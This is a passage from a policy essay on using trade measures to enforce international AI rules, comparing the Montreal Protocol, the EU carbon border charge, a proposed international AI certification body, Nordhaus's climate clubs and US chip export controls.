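China is the hardest case for an AI version of Article 4, and it is also the country the race argument is about. A ban on selling chips hurts only a country that can't make enough of its own, and China is already trying to make enough. The longer the ban lasts, the more China gains from succeeding. Members could also refuse to buy Chinese AI products, but China has a large home market and could retaliate by withholding other goods.

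Montreal's threshold for entry into force would not ensure that China joined either. A treaty that required ratification by countries with two-thirds of the world's AI computing power might take effect without China, since by Abiri's figures the United States has about ten times China's capacity. To protect American developers from Chinese competition, the treaty would have to specifically require China's ratification, which would give Beijing as well as Washington a veto.

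The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the closest published proposal to an AI version of Article 4. Its Article VI creates a presumption against selling AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to non-parties. Members could normally sell each other chips, but selling equipment would need the consent of a council that starts with only the United States and China. The stricter rule for equipment is meant to prevent a country from joining, building its own chip industry and then leaving. Scher and colleagues see access to chips as a reason to join. Non-parties could still rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet, though members could end that access too.

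Their Article VI restricts what members sell but, unlike Montreal's Article 4, does not ban imports from non-parties. They cite nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and Western controls on exports to the communist bloc during the Cold War as precedents for the restrictions, rather than the Montreal Protocol. In their plan the United States and China lead the agreement from the start, so the restrictions are aimed at other countries. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused without worldwide enforcement, another country might catch up in a couple of years. The trade restrictions are meant to prevent the second outcome. To prevent the first, the plan relies on both governments coming to see the danger as extreme, and they acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

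Other writers on AI have used the Montreal Protocol more loosely. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), which proposes a single international body to develop advanced AI, cites it as proof that countries can agree to phase out something dangerous. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how the Protocol and other treaties end, and finds that none of them names conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse.

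Finke's figures also show how little time an AI treaty would have to attract members. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so an outsider that obtained enough chips could start a large training run within the year. The Montreal Protocol had more time to attract members. Eight years after it took effect, it had 163 members and some countries had still not joined.

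## The EU carbon border charge as a model for AI

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) makes importers pay for the carbon dioxide (CO2) released in making foreign goods. It still lets those goods in, whereas members of the Montreal Protocol refused to buy CFCs from countries outside it. European producers pay for their emissions under the Emissions Trading System (ETS), and the EU created CBAM so that they would not lose business to competitors that pay little or nothing. CBAM has stayed in force through its first year, unlike the aviation charge. A government could try to use a similar charge to keep AI developers from losing business because of the cost of safety rules.

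### What importers pay for

Since 1 January 2026, the charge has applied to aluminium, cement, electricity, iron and steel, hydrogen and fertilisers (Balkan Green Energy News, 2026). The European importer owes it, not the foreign factory. Importers of up to 50 tonnes of these goods a year are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover electricity or hydrogen. According to ICAP, a partnership of governments with carbon markets, the Commission calculates that this spares 90% of importers while keeping 99% of the emissions covered. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2083* (European Parliament and Council, 2025) requires larger importers to get authorisation and customs officers to turn away goods from those who lack it.

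Importers must hand in one certificate for each tonne of CO2 they have to pay for. Before any deduction for a carbon price paid abroad, the number of certificates is

*N* = *M* × (*E* − *F* × *K* × *B*)

Here *M* is the weight of the goods in tonnes and *E* is the CO2 released in making each tonne. The rest of the formula accounts for the allowances that European factories still get free. *B* is a benchmark for the product, in tonnes of CO2 per tonne of goods, and *F* is the share of that benchmark still covered by free allowances, which falls from 97.5% in 2026 to zero in 2034. *K* is a correction that reduces everyone's free allowances equally if there aren't enough. Without this deduction, importers would pay for emissions that their European competitors could release for free.

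An importer can establish *E* by having an accredited verifier check the factory's actual emissions. Otherwise it must use a default value that the Commission sets for the product and country. If the Commission has no reliable data for a country, it uses the average of the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions per tonne. The Commission also adds a mark-up to default values. McCloskey's *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic* gives the mark-up as 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% in 2028. A factory with low emissions therefore has a good reason to have them verified. On 100 tonnes of steel with a default of 1.9 tonnes of CO2 per tonne, the 30% mark-up alone adds 57 tonnes of CO2, or €4,275 at a carbon price of €75 per tonne.

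Importers can also deduct a carbon price that the producer paid abroad, net of rebates and free allowances. The Commission set detailed rules for this in 2026. They recognise carbon-pricing systems in Turkey, China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom, among others, according to SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*.

### A steel shipment in 2034 and in 2026

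Suppose an importer brings in 100 tonnes of steel, each responsible for 1.9 tonnes of CO2. The EU carbon price is €75 and the producer has already paid €10 per tonne of CO2 at home. In 2034, when the free allowances are gone, the importer owes

100 × 1.9 × (75 − 10) = €12,350

The charge for 2026 is much smaller. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (2025) sets a benchmark of 1.370 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of hot-rolled coil from a blast furnace, for importers who use default values. The importer subtracts 97.5% of the benchmark, or 1.336 tonnes, from the 1.9 tonnes emitted per tonne of steel and pays for the remaining 0.564. The shipment therefore needs certificates for 56.4 tonnes of CO2 instead of 190, and these cost about €4,230. If the EU accepts the whole €1,900 that the producer paid at home, the importer owes about €2,330, less than a fifth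 of the full charge.

| Year | Share of benchmark still free | Tonnes of CO2 charged | Amount owed after the €1,900 deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | 56.4 | €2,330 |
| 2028 | 90% | 66.7 | €3,100 |
| 2030 | 51.5% | 119.4 | €7,060 |
| 2032 | 26.5% | 153.7 | €9,630 |
| 2034 | 0% | 190 | €12,350 |

The free shares come from the timetable in McCloskey's *Provisional CBAM calculation values pass committee vote*. The other figures assume a constant carbon price, a constant benchmark and no correction (*K* = 1). If the EU has to reduce free allowances, importers will owe more.

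Under the 97.5% figure for 2026, an importer pays 2.5% of the full charge only if the factory's emissions exactly match the benchmark. The importer may owe nothing for goods from a cleaner factory, but pays the full price for every tonne of CO2 above the benchmark. The charge therefore gives the dirtiest factories a strong reason to cut their emissions even in its first year.

The certificate price follows the price of ETS allowances. It was €75.36 in the first quarter of 2026, €75.28 in the second and €82.32 in the third, according to SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026* (2026). The Commission scheduled the fourth-quarter figure for 4 January 2027. At the third-quarter price, the importer in the example would owe about €4,640 before the foreign deduction. For unwrought Chinese aluminium, the cost is about €157 per tonne of metal, according to the Shanghai metals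 information service SMM's *Q3 CBAM certificate price rises to EUR82.32 as aluminium costs increase* (2026).

Importers have not paid the charge yet, because certificates only go on sale on 1 February 2027. They must hand in certificates for their 2026 imports by 30 September 2027. The penalty for each missing certificate is €100, adjusted for inflation, according to Mondaq.

### Measuring emissions is hard even for steel

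The verification system was not ready when the charge began. CemNet's *Markets sharply lower on speculators reducing positions in fear of system changes* (2026) reported a lack of certified verifiers in exporting countries. It warned that cement makers without a verifier might face several times the correct charge, because their importers would have to use default values. Verifiers could not apply to join the EU's register until September 2026. The Commission had to correct its default values in July.

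The benchmarks also caused problems. Some steelmakers use iron reduced with natural gas instead of coke. Under the benchmark the EU first applied to such iron, their steel would have received a deduction larger than its emissions and owed nothing for the first years, while cleaner steel from recycled scrap would have had to pay. The Commission fixed this by creating a separate benchmark for gas-reduced iron. When the unit is a tonne of CO2, officials can at least notice such a mistake and calculate a correction.

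### Effects on leakage and on other countries' carbon prices

Estimates of CBAM's effect on leakage still have to come from economic models. In 2014, Branger and Quirion reviewed 25 modelling studies of border adjustments. On average, the models predicted that for every 100 tonnes of CO2 a group of countries cut, emissions elsewhere would rise by 14 tonnes without a border adjustment and 6 tonnes with one. The studies cover many hypothetical schemes rather than CBAM itself. Trade figures for 2026 won't isolate CBAM's effect, because European factories still receive most of their free allowances, which also discourage them from moving abroad.

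The deduction for foreign carbon prices gives other governments a reason to introduce their own. In the 2034 example, the producer's government collects €1,900 and the EU collects €12,350. If that government raised its carbon price to €75, it would collect the whole €14,250 and the EU would get nothing, but the shipment's total carbon cost would be the same.

The EU accepts a foreign carbon price only if it applies to goods sold domestically as well as to exports. A country that sends a tenth of its steel to the EU would have to charge for the other nine-tenths too, so the incentive to adopt a carbon price is strong only where producers depend on European customers. The economist William Nordhaus's proposed climate club would put more pressure on other countries by imposing a flat tariff on everything non-members export to members.

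The list of recognised systems is weak evidence of CBAM's influence. South Korea has had a carbon market since 2015 and China has had a national one since 2021, while CBAM became law only in 2023. China has since extended its market to steel, cement and aluminium, but it had long planned to add more industries. CBAM's influence is more likely in Turkey, which passed the climate law behind its carbon market in 2025. S&P Global counts Turkey among the countries most exposed to CBAM, along with Brazil, Canada and South Africa. CBAM probably sped up Turkey's decision and may have influenced China's expansion.

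### The handicap that remains for exporters

CBAM protects European producers only in the EU market. In 2034, a European steelmaker with the emissions in the example will pay €14,250 in carbon costs on 100 tonnes of steel, wherever it sells the steel. In Brazil it may compete with a producer that has paid only €1,900, and nobody there will charge that producer the other €12,350. For now, the free allowances cover much of this gap, but they shrink as CBAM grows.

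The EU could refund the carbon cost when steel leaves Europe, as countries do with value-added tax, but this would be legally risky. Russia already claims that the free allowances are an export subsidy, and a refund that only exporters received would be easier to challenge. A refund would also give factories that produce mainly for export less reason to cut emissions.

### The WTO case and the search for exemptions

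Russia opened a dispute over CBAM at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2025, objecting to the default values, the method for calculating emissions and the certification requirements, among other features (Squire Patton Boggs, *Russia Brings WTO Claims Against CBAM and Other Countries Express Serious Concerns*). The EU refused to hold consultations because of Russia's war against Ukraine. On 24 July 2026, it objected to the creation of a panel to judge the case and told other members that CBAM was "non-discriminatory and even-handed" (European External Action Service, *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026*, 2026). WTO rules allow only one such objection, and the members set up the panel on 25 September (Ziegler, *Panel to review EU carbon border adjustment mechanism and emissions trading scheme*, 2026).

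A WTO ruling may take years and may have no effect. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of new judges, so the dispute could stall on appeal, according to EFE's *La OMC crea un panel para dirimir la disputa UE-Rusia*.

India, China and the United States are among 18 WTO members that have reserved the right to take part as third parties in Russia's case against the charge (Financial Express' *India joins Russia-EU CBAM dispute to protect exporters' interests*). Third parties needn't support Russia, but India and China have jointly called carbon border taxes "discriminatory", along with Brazil and South Africa. Garg (2026), in *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*, also describes the objection that it is unfair to hold developing countries to the same climate obligations as rich ones. CBAM makes no allowance for a country's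 wealth or past emissions, whereas the Montreal Protocol gave poorer members money and ten extra years to comply.

The United States has sought relief through its trade truce with the EU. In a joint statement in August 2025, the EU responded to American concerns about smaller companies by promising to work on more flexibility in how it applies CBAM, but it did not promise an exemption.

Countries get a full exemption mainly by joining the EU's carbon market or linking their own market to it, as Switzerland has done. The Commission's original proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)564*, already included this condition. At a summit in May 2025, Britain and the EU agreed to work towards linking their markets. A country therefore qualifies by having an equivalent policy rather than by being an ally. An AI version would need an equally clear test of equivalence.

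### Which AI rules could use a border charge?

The EU's Emissions Trading System (ETS) applies to factories in Europe, so without the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) a foreign factory could sell steel there without paying for carbon. The AI Act applies to sales, so a developer in Hangzhou already has to meet the same testing duties as one in Paris before it sells to Europeans. If the Commission enforces the Act equally, a border charge would have no cost difference to remove. A charge would make sense only alongside a rule on development itself, such as a tax on training or a limit on data centres' electricity use.

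A tax on training would be the closest match to a carbon price because computation, like carbon, can be measured in standard units. Suppose the EU charged developers in Europe €1 million for every 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training. A Munich company that used 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would owe €40 million. To protect the Munich company from untaxed competition, the EU would also have to charge the Hangzhou company for the hypothetical model Lotus, which took the same amount of computation to train.

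It isn't clear how much to charge. Each tonne of steel has its own emissions, whereas every customer of a model uses the product of the same training run. If the Hangzhou company earned €20 million a year in Europe, a bill for the full €40 million would probably drive it out of the European market. If it paid in proportion to its European sales, and these were 2% of its total, it would owe €800,000. The Munich company would owe €40 million even if it sold half its services outside Europe. A sales-based charge would therefore leave the Munich company with the same problem abroad that European steelmakers have.

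Computation is also a poor measure of danger. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to train a model of a given capability. At that rate, a developer who waited two years could train an equally capable and equally dangerous model and pay a ninth of the tax, about €4.4 million.

### Safety has no price per tonne

A charge on unsafe AI models would need a price for the risks they pose, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, but no market trades those risks. The carbon price comes from companies trading a limited number of allowances in the EU Emissions Trading System (ETS). It makes sense to charge the same for each tonne of CO2 because every tonne does the same damage.

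The EU could try to set the charge equal to the expected harm. If a model had a one in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that cost €1 trillion, the charge would be €100 million a year. At one in 1,000 it would be €1 billion, and at one in a million it would be €1 million. Experts disagree by at least that much about some AI risks, so the EU would have little basis for choosing among these charges.

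The alternative is to charge developers what they saved by skipping safety work, regardless of the danger. This is closer to CBAM, which is meant to equalise costs. But testing is mostly a fixed cost, so a €10 million saving comes to €10 per subscriber for a developer with a million European subscribers and €1,000 per subscriber for one with 10,000. A fixed charge would keep small foreign developers out, while a charge of €10 per subscriber would collect only €100,000 from the smaller developer, which also saved €10 million.

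### Checking the process and collecting the money

A customs officer can't tell from an AI model how its developer tested it, just as they can't tell from a coil of steel how much carbon was emitted in making it. Under CBAM, a verifier visits the factory and can compare the producer's claims with its purchases of coal, gas and ore. An AI auditor could similarly compare claims about training with electricity bills and computer logs. It would be much harder to check whether the developer had searched thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, because two companies could spend the same amount and write equally long reports even if only one had made a serious effort.

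Default values are the part of CBAM that would transfer best to AI. Regulators often struggle to get information from foreign developers, so they could treat any model without independent verification as having failed the tests, which would leave the developer to prove it was safe. CBAM's early trouble shows that this requires enough qualified verifiers, or even careful developers will be penalised. Governments would also have to let foreign auditors into their companies' laboratories, which the United States and China would be reluctant to do.

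AI services do not pass through customs as steel does, but the EU could still collect a charge on paid ones. It already requires foreign companies to pay value-added tax on digital services they sell to Europeans, based on where the customer lives, and an AI charge could use the same system. The US government would probably see the charge as another digital tax and threaten tariffs, as it has done before.

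Free model downloads are a bigger problem because there is no sale to tax. The EU could charge European companies that build products on a downloaded model, much as CBAM charges the importer, but it couldn't charge everyone who ran a copy at home. The charge also wouldn't easily reach foreign goods and services made with AI. CBAM has the same weakness with cars, since a carmaker outside Europe can use steel from high-emission plants and export the finished car to the EU without paying the charge.

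### Charging for a danger or refusing it entry

CBAM doesn't limit how much high-carbon steel authorised importers can bring into the EU, as long as they pay the charge. That is acceptable for carbon because each shipment does little damage and emissions cuts elsewhere can offset it.

A charge could work for AI rules where payment can make up for the harm or cancel an unfair saving. For example, if European developers had to pay authors for the books they used in training, the EU could charge foreign developers a similar amount and give it to the authors. The authors would be no worse off than if the foreign developers had paid them directly.

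Money can't repair the harm from a model that helps someone start an epidemic. If the developer pays €10 million instead of testing the model, the untested model is still on the market, and the developer can say it has met its legal obligations. For this kind of danger, the regulator needs to keep the model off the market until the developer has tested it and fixed any problems found. The AI Act already gives the Commission a version of this power.

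CBAM also depends on the power to refuse entry, because importers pay only when customs officers will otherwise stop their goods. An AI charge would need the same threat, and a regulator able to block a model whose developer hasn't paid could also block one that hasn't passed its tests, so adding a charge would achieve very little against the most serious dangers.

A border charge also can't compensate for a halt to development. If the EU stopped its developers from training more capable models, foreign companies would sell Europeans products that no European company was allowed to make. There would be no European cost for the charge to match, so the EU would have to either admit the foreign models and let its own developers lose customers, or exclude those models and go without them.

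Even for suitable rules, the EU's timetable would be too slow for AI. The Commission proposed CBAM in July 2021, the first charges applied four and a half years later, and the full charge will apply only in 2034.

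## A proposed certification system for countries that regulate AI

The EU's carbon charge depends on inspecting individual foreign factories. Governments could instead judge whether a whole country regulates its AI developers properly, and restrict trade with it if it doesn't. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) to make that judgment. Two of the twelve co-authors worked for Microsoft, one of the companies the system would regulate.

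### From minimum standards to trade bans

The IAIO would first develop minimum standards with national regulators and AI companies. In one version that Trager and colleagues sketch, a country would have to license every model trained with more than about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It would also have to license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips and companies that train large models. Before training a model, a developer would tell the regulator what data and hardware it planned to use, and the developer or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed developers and projects.

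These duties begin earlier than most of those in the EU AI Act. A company that trained a large model purely for its own use would still need a licence.

The IAIO would then audit each country, checking its laws and its ability to enforce them. It would certify countries rather than companies, so a careful developer in a country that failed the audit would be in the same position as a careless one. This would give the careful developer a reason to lobby its own government for better regulation.

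Member countries would impose the penalties through their own trade laws, by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. For example, a furniture maker in Vietnam might design a chair with Lotus, the hypothetical model from Hangzhou. If China were uncertified, members would refuse the chair even if Vietnam had passed its audit.

Members could also stop exporting chips, models and AI products to uncertified countries. Certification wouldn't guarantee a supply of chips, because exporters such as the United States already restrict sales for other reasons.

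### Voluntary and compulsory trade bans

*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) describes a basic and a strong version of the system. In the basic version, each member chooses whether to impose the trade bans. In the strong version, a country must write the bans into its own law before the IAIO will certify it.

The basic version encourages free-riding, because a member that kept selling chips to an uncertified country would win the business that other members had given up. In the strong version, that member would risk losing its certification and therefore its AI trade with all the other members. Trager and colleagues argue that this reverses the usual problem with sanctions, because members would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

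Trager, Kreps and Harack's summary of the plan, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, makes the import ban one of the standards and the export ban an optional extra. The full proposal would give countries some time before the bans became compulsory.

Trager and colleagues concede that launching the strong version would take more political will. They also warn that if an important country left, others might follow until the agreement reverted to the basic version or collapsed. Even if no country left, the IAIO would have to be willing to decertify members that broke the rules. The other members would lose trade with a decertified country, so they would have a reason to press the IAIO to overlook the breach.

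### Aviation, shipping and money laundering

The proposal borrows from three international bodies that already assess countries. One is ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, which audits how well governments supervise aviation and publishes the results, but leaves penalties to its members. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds that the country's supervision falls below ICAO standards. China and the EU have related rules.

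The International Maritime Organization also audits governments but has no enforcement powers of its own. Ports can detain or turn away ships from a country that falls short, and other countries' ships risk costly inspections if they use that country's ports. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, puts countries with weak controls on a "black" or "grey" list. It examines whether a country's laws work in practice, as the IAIO would.

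Kyrgyzstan's experience after a 2016 ICAO audit shows how a bad result can lead to change. ICAO had identified a "significant safety concern", its term for a possible failure in a government's ability to oversee aviation. Experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States provided training in Kyrgyzstan, while France, Britain and Singapore donated courses. ICAO later announced that the concern had been resolved. Because Kyrgyzstan received so much help, it is unclear how much the threat of losing flights contributed.

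Trager and colleagues also cite broader results. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, though they note that its effect on money laundering is hard to assess. Aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding, to 23 in 2019, even though the number of passengers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must account for much of that improvement.

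Countries can also cooperate more easily on aviation than on AI. Governments gain no military advantage from letting their airlines fly unsafe planes, but they might expect one from letting their AI developers skip safety tests. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers' interests diverge more on AI than on aviation.

### How tariffs hold Nordhaus's climate club together

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) calculates how large a trade penalty would persuade countries to join a climate agreement. Members of the proposed club adopt a minimum carbon price and impose a flat tariff on non-members.

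Without a penalty, each country has little reason to cut emissions because most of the benefit goes to others. If the world consisted of ten identical countries acting alone, each would set its carbon price at a tenth of the best level for the world. Voluntary agreements don't help much. In a simple version of the problem, stable groups contain only two or three countries, because each new member raises the carbon price the group wants, and a higher price makes leaving more tempting.

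The full model divides the world into 15 regions, using data from 2011. It assumes that each region pursues its own economic interest, that regions do not pay each other to join, and that non-members do not retaliate. A club is stable if no group of regions can do better by joining or leaving. Nordhaus tested tariffs from 0% to 10% with minimum carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 per tonne of CO2.

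No region joined without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25, a 1% tariff brought in nine of the 15 regions, and a 3% tariff was enough to achieve all the potential gains from cooperation. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5% to achieve nearly all of them. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region. With medium tariffs, aiming for $100 produced a lower average carbon price than aiming for $50, because most regions stayed out and paid the tariff.

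His example of the American decision shows why the tariff works. It assumes that the carbon price is $25 and that all the other rich countries have joined. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| American choice | Cost of cutting emissions | Benefit from less climate damage | Effect on trade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join, no tariff | −11.9 | 10.7 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Stay out, no tariff | −0.3 | 7.3 | 0 | 7.0 |
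| Join, 4% tariff | −11.9 | 10.7 | 36.7 | 35.5 |
| Stay out, 4% tariff | −0.3 | 7.3 | −15.6 | −8.6 |

The United States does $8.2 billion better by staying out if there is no tariff, but $44.1 billion better by joining if there is a 4% tariff. Most of the change comes from the $36.7 billion it gains by imposing tariffs on others, and the rest from the $15.6 billion it saves by avoiding them. A small tariff can make the country that imposes it richer because foreign sellers lower their prices to absorb part of the cost.

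This makes the assumption about retaliation very important. If non-members retaliated enough to cancel the $36.7 billion, the United States would lose $1.2 billion by joining and $8.6 billion by staying out. It would still join, but its advantage would fall from $44.1 billion to $7.4 billion. China's response to the EU's aviation charge suggests that outsiders might not accept a real club's tariff without retaliating. Nordhaus proposes amending international trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation.

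The IAIO's bans would give members no such income. A ban on imports deprives customers of products they want, and a ban on chip exports reduces chip makers' sales. Nordhaus warns that sanctions are harder to sustain when they also hurt the countries imposing them. His participation results therefore probably overstate how easily an AI club with similar demands could attract members. The failure at $100 still shows that a club needs heavier penalties if it asks members to give up more.

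### Tracing AI through supply chains

As with goods made using CFCs, a customs officer can't tell from a chair which AI model helped design it.

Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and expect export controls to adapt. They mention the Forest Stewardship Council's system for tracking certified timber from owner to owner, and new standards for recording the origin of digital files. Such a record might identify the model that produced an image, but it wouldn't help much with the chair, because the furniture maker could copy the measurements from Lotus into an ordinary drawing. Members could make importers declare which models their suppliers used, but proving a declaration false would usually require access to the supplier's records.

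A ban limited to AI models and services would be easier to enforce but would cost outsiders less. Nordhaus considered a similarly narrow penalty, duties based on the carbon content of imports, and found that it was complicated and did little to attract members, partly because so much pollution comes from producing things that countries don't export. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates. He therefore preferred a tariff on all goods from non-members, for which customs officers need to know only the country of origin.

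An AI club could do the same, but a tariff on shoes would be hard to justify as protection against dangerous AI. Trager and colleagues believe their narrower bans are compatible with WTO rules, which have exceptions for safety and national security. A WTO panel might ask whether a ban was necessary or whether a less restrictive measure would do. They think a ban would probably pass if it followed an international standard and reduced the risk. This is plausible for a ban on an untested chatbot, but much less so for a ban on the chair, which is equally safe whichever model designed it.

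### Military and state projects

The IAIO would not cover AI that a government builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. Trager and colleagues exclude it because arms control is slow and difficult, and because companies lead the development of advanced AI. In 2022 American companies invested about $47 billion in AI, while the American government invested about $3 billion. Trager and colleagues also expect civilian rules to make military AI safer, since armed forces rely on civilian technology. They expect regulators to gain experience with methods they could later use for military projects.

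The exclusion leaves most of the lead version of the race argument unanswered, because a government worried about losing a military advantage could take direct control of a laboratory and thereby remove its work from the system.

A ban on chip exports to uncertified countries would also affect their state projects, which need chips too. But a certified country could still buy chips for civilian data centres and transfer them to its armed forces. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could track who owns advanced chips and where they are, which would make such transfers easier to detect.

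### Certifying a great power

The United States and China would be reluctant to let an international inspector see how their best models work, since the inspector might pass the information to a rival. Under the proposal, each country's own regulator would therefore inspect its companies, and the IAIO would assess the regulator. This protects commercial secrets but makes the audit less convincing. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), compared self-inspection to a lift that only the building's owner had checked.

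Trager and colleagues propose further safeguards. The countries with the most advanced AI industries could have reserved seats on the IAIO's board, as leading nuclear countries do at the IAEA. A country that distrusted the IAIO's audits could carry out its own, as the FAA does in aviation. The IAIO might also be an independent non-profit organisation or a partnership between governments and companies, which could make it less vulnerable to disputes within the United Nations.

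Punishing a great power would still be hard. If the United States failed an audit, European members would have to ban the models behind nearly all their chatbot traffic. If China failed, a strict ban on goods made with Chinese AI could disrupt a large part of world trade. The board would therefore face strong pressure to pass both countries. ICAO members lose far less when they refuse flights from a small country.

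Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a few major countries and admitting others later. They say a smaller club could start sooner and share sensitive information more easily, though countries outside it might see its standards as less legitimate. In late 2026, such a club would almost certainly have to start without the United States, since President Trump opposes global AI regulation. The EU and its partners would have a large market and ASML's chipmaking machines, but they would have to choose between giving up American models and exempting them from the ban.

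A club with the United States but without China would have much more leverage, because it could withhold American chips and models from countries that depend on them. But China might still refuse to join, and American politicians would still worry about losing their country's lead.

Iverson (2024) modifies Nordhaus's climate club so that a small core of countries could achieve more. The core sets a high carbon price, and other countries must adopt a fixed fraction of it or face tariffs. This gives the core a reason to raise its own price, because the price required of other countries rises with it. In his model, the stable core is the United States and the EU, and the system achieves about a third of the ideal global emissions cut. An AI club could similarly require full licensing in countries with leading developers and lighter rules everywhere else. But Iverson's result again depends on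 American membership.

### Costs to poorer countries

A country without leading AI developers could still need certification to buy advanced chips and export goods made with AI. Many governments are not ready to regulate AI. Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international financial watchdog, wrote in August 2026 that many countries lacked systems to manage the deployment of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability*.

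Trager and colleagues answer that the IAIO could inspect companies for governments that asked it to. Those governments would still have to punish violations, but they would not need to build an expensive technical agency. The IAIO would also help countries develop their own regulators, and it or a separate organisation would share safe AI technology with them. Someone would have to pay for this help, as richer countries did under the Montreal Protocol.

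Besides the cost of inspections, the system would impose costs on companies that rely on AI models from uncertified countries. A Kenyan software company might build its products on a free Chinese model because it can't afford an American one. If China stayed uncertified, the company would have to replace the model or lose its customers in member countries, even if Kenya had passed its own audit.

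Nordhaus would exempt the poorest countries from his club's obligations until they reached middle income. A similar exemption from AI rules would do little harm while these countries trained no large models, but it would need a limit on training, or developers could move there to avoid the rules.

Nordhaus's results also show that a uniform rule can cost some countries much more than others. Across all combinations of carbon prices and tariffs above zero, Canada joined in 88% of cases and the EU in 83%, but India joined in only 53% and South Africa in 45%. South Africa was often worse off whether it joined or not, because its economy emits a lot of carbon for its size.

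### Outsiders under the 2025 draft treaty

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in 2025 has no import ban, so its members would not have to trace AI through foreign supply chains. But it would restrict them much more than the IAIO would, because it would prohibit training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the level at which Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a licence. Countries would thus have more reason to stay out, since they would avoid the stricter limit without facing an import ban.

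## Conditions on foreign access to American AI chips

A country that controls something others need can attach conditions to selling it without a treaty. The United States does this with the most advanced AI chips, which American companies such as Nvidia design. Its conditions are meant to keep the chips, and the computing power they provide, away from China and other rivals. It could also require foreign buyers to test their AI models for dangerous capabilities, but none of its main chip rules does.

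### How American law follows a chip abroad

American law can require a licence to export a chip from the United States, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it to a new user or use within a foreign country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides when a licence is needed. If a data centre in Malaysia bought Nvidia chips in 2024 and wants to sell them to a company in China in 2027, it needs permission from BIS, although neither company is American.

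TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, so many of them never enter the United States. The foreign direct product rule brings them under American law anyway, because it covers certain foreign goods made with American technology, software or equipment. A chip covered by this rule stays covered after a foreign company builds it into a server (National Law Review, 2026). American law also forbids companies to deal in or service a chip they know was exported illegally, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026).

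A licence requirement isn't necessarily a ban, because BIS reviews some applications case by case. It reviews others under a "presumption of denial", which means it will normally refuse. BIS has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In October 2023 it extended the licence requirement to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operate. According to Mondaq, BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement still applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, such as those in Singapore or Malaysia.

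### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the much broader AI Diffusion Rule. It created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025). A buyer's access depended on its country's tier. Close allies faced few limits, while countries under American arms embargoes, including China, could get almost no chips. Most other countries were in Tier Two, where the rule capped the quantity of chips, though a small buyer could get about 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence.

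Data-centre companies that met security conditions could get advance approval, which spared them from needing individual licences. The rule also controlled the weights, or trained numbers, of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Without this control, a foreign rival denied the chips to train a model might have obtained a finished American one instead.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) said in its summary of the rule that the system would "cultivate secure ecosystems for the responsible diffusion and use of AI". The caps would have limited how many chips could be diverted if the bureau misjudged a buyer, which security conditions alone could not do. They would also have kept most of the world's AI computing power in the United States and allied countries.

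Microsoft wanted to keep the security conditions and drop the caps. It complained in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* that Tier Two included friendly countries such as Poland, Switzerland, Israel and Singapore. It predicted that customers there would worry about running short of American chips and turn to Chinese suppliers, as many countries had bought Chinese 5G equipment a decade earlier. Microsoft was planning to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, some of it in these countries, so it stood to gain from looser limits. But it had a good point about Poland, where a cap on a well-guarded Microsoft data centre would do little to stop smuggling.

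Nobody can say whether the caps would have driven customers to China, because the caps were never enforced. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule eighteen months later, as part of another rule on rented computing power.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

Chinese companies could apparently rent the American AI chips they were not allowed to buy. A company in Shanghai could send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result without any chip entering China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers.

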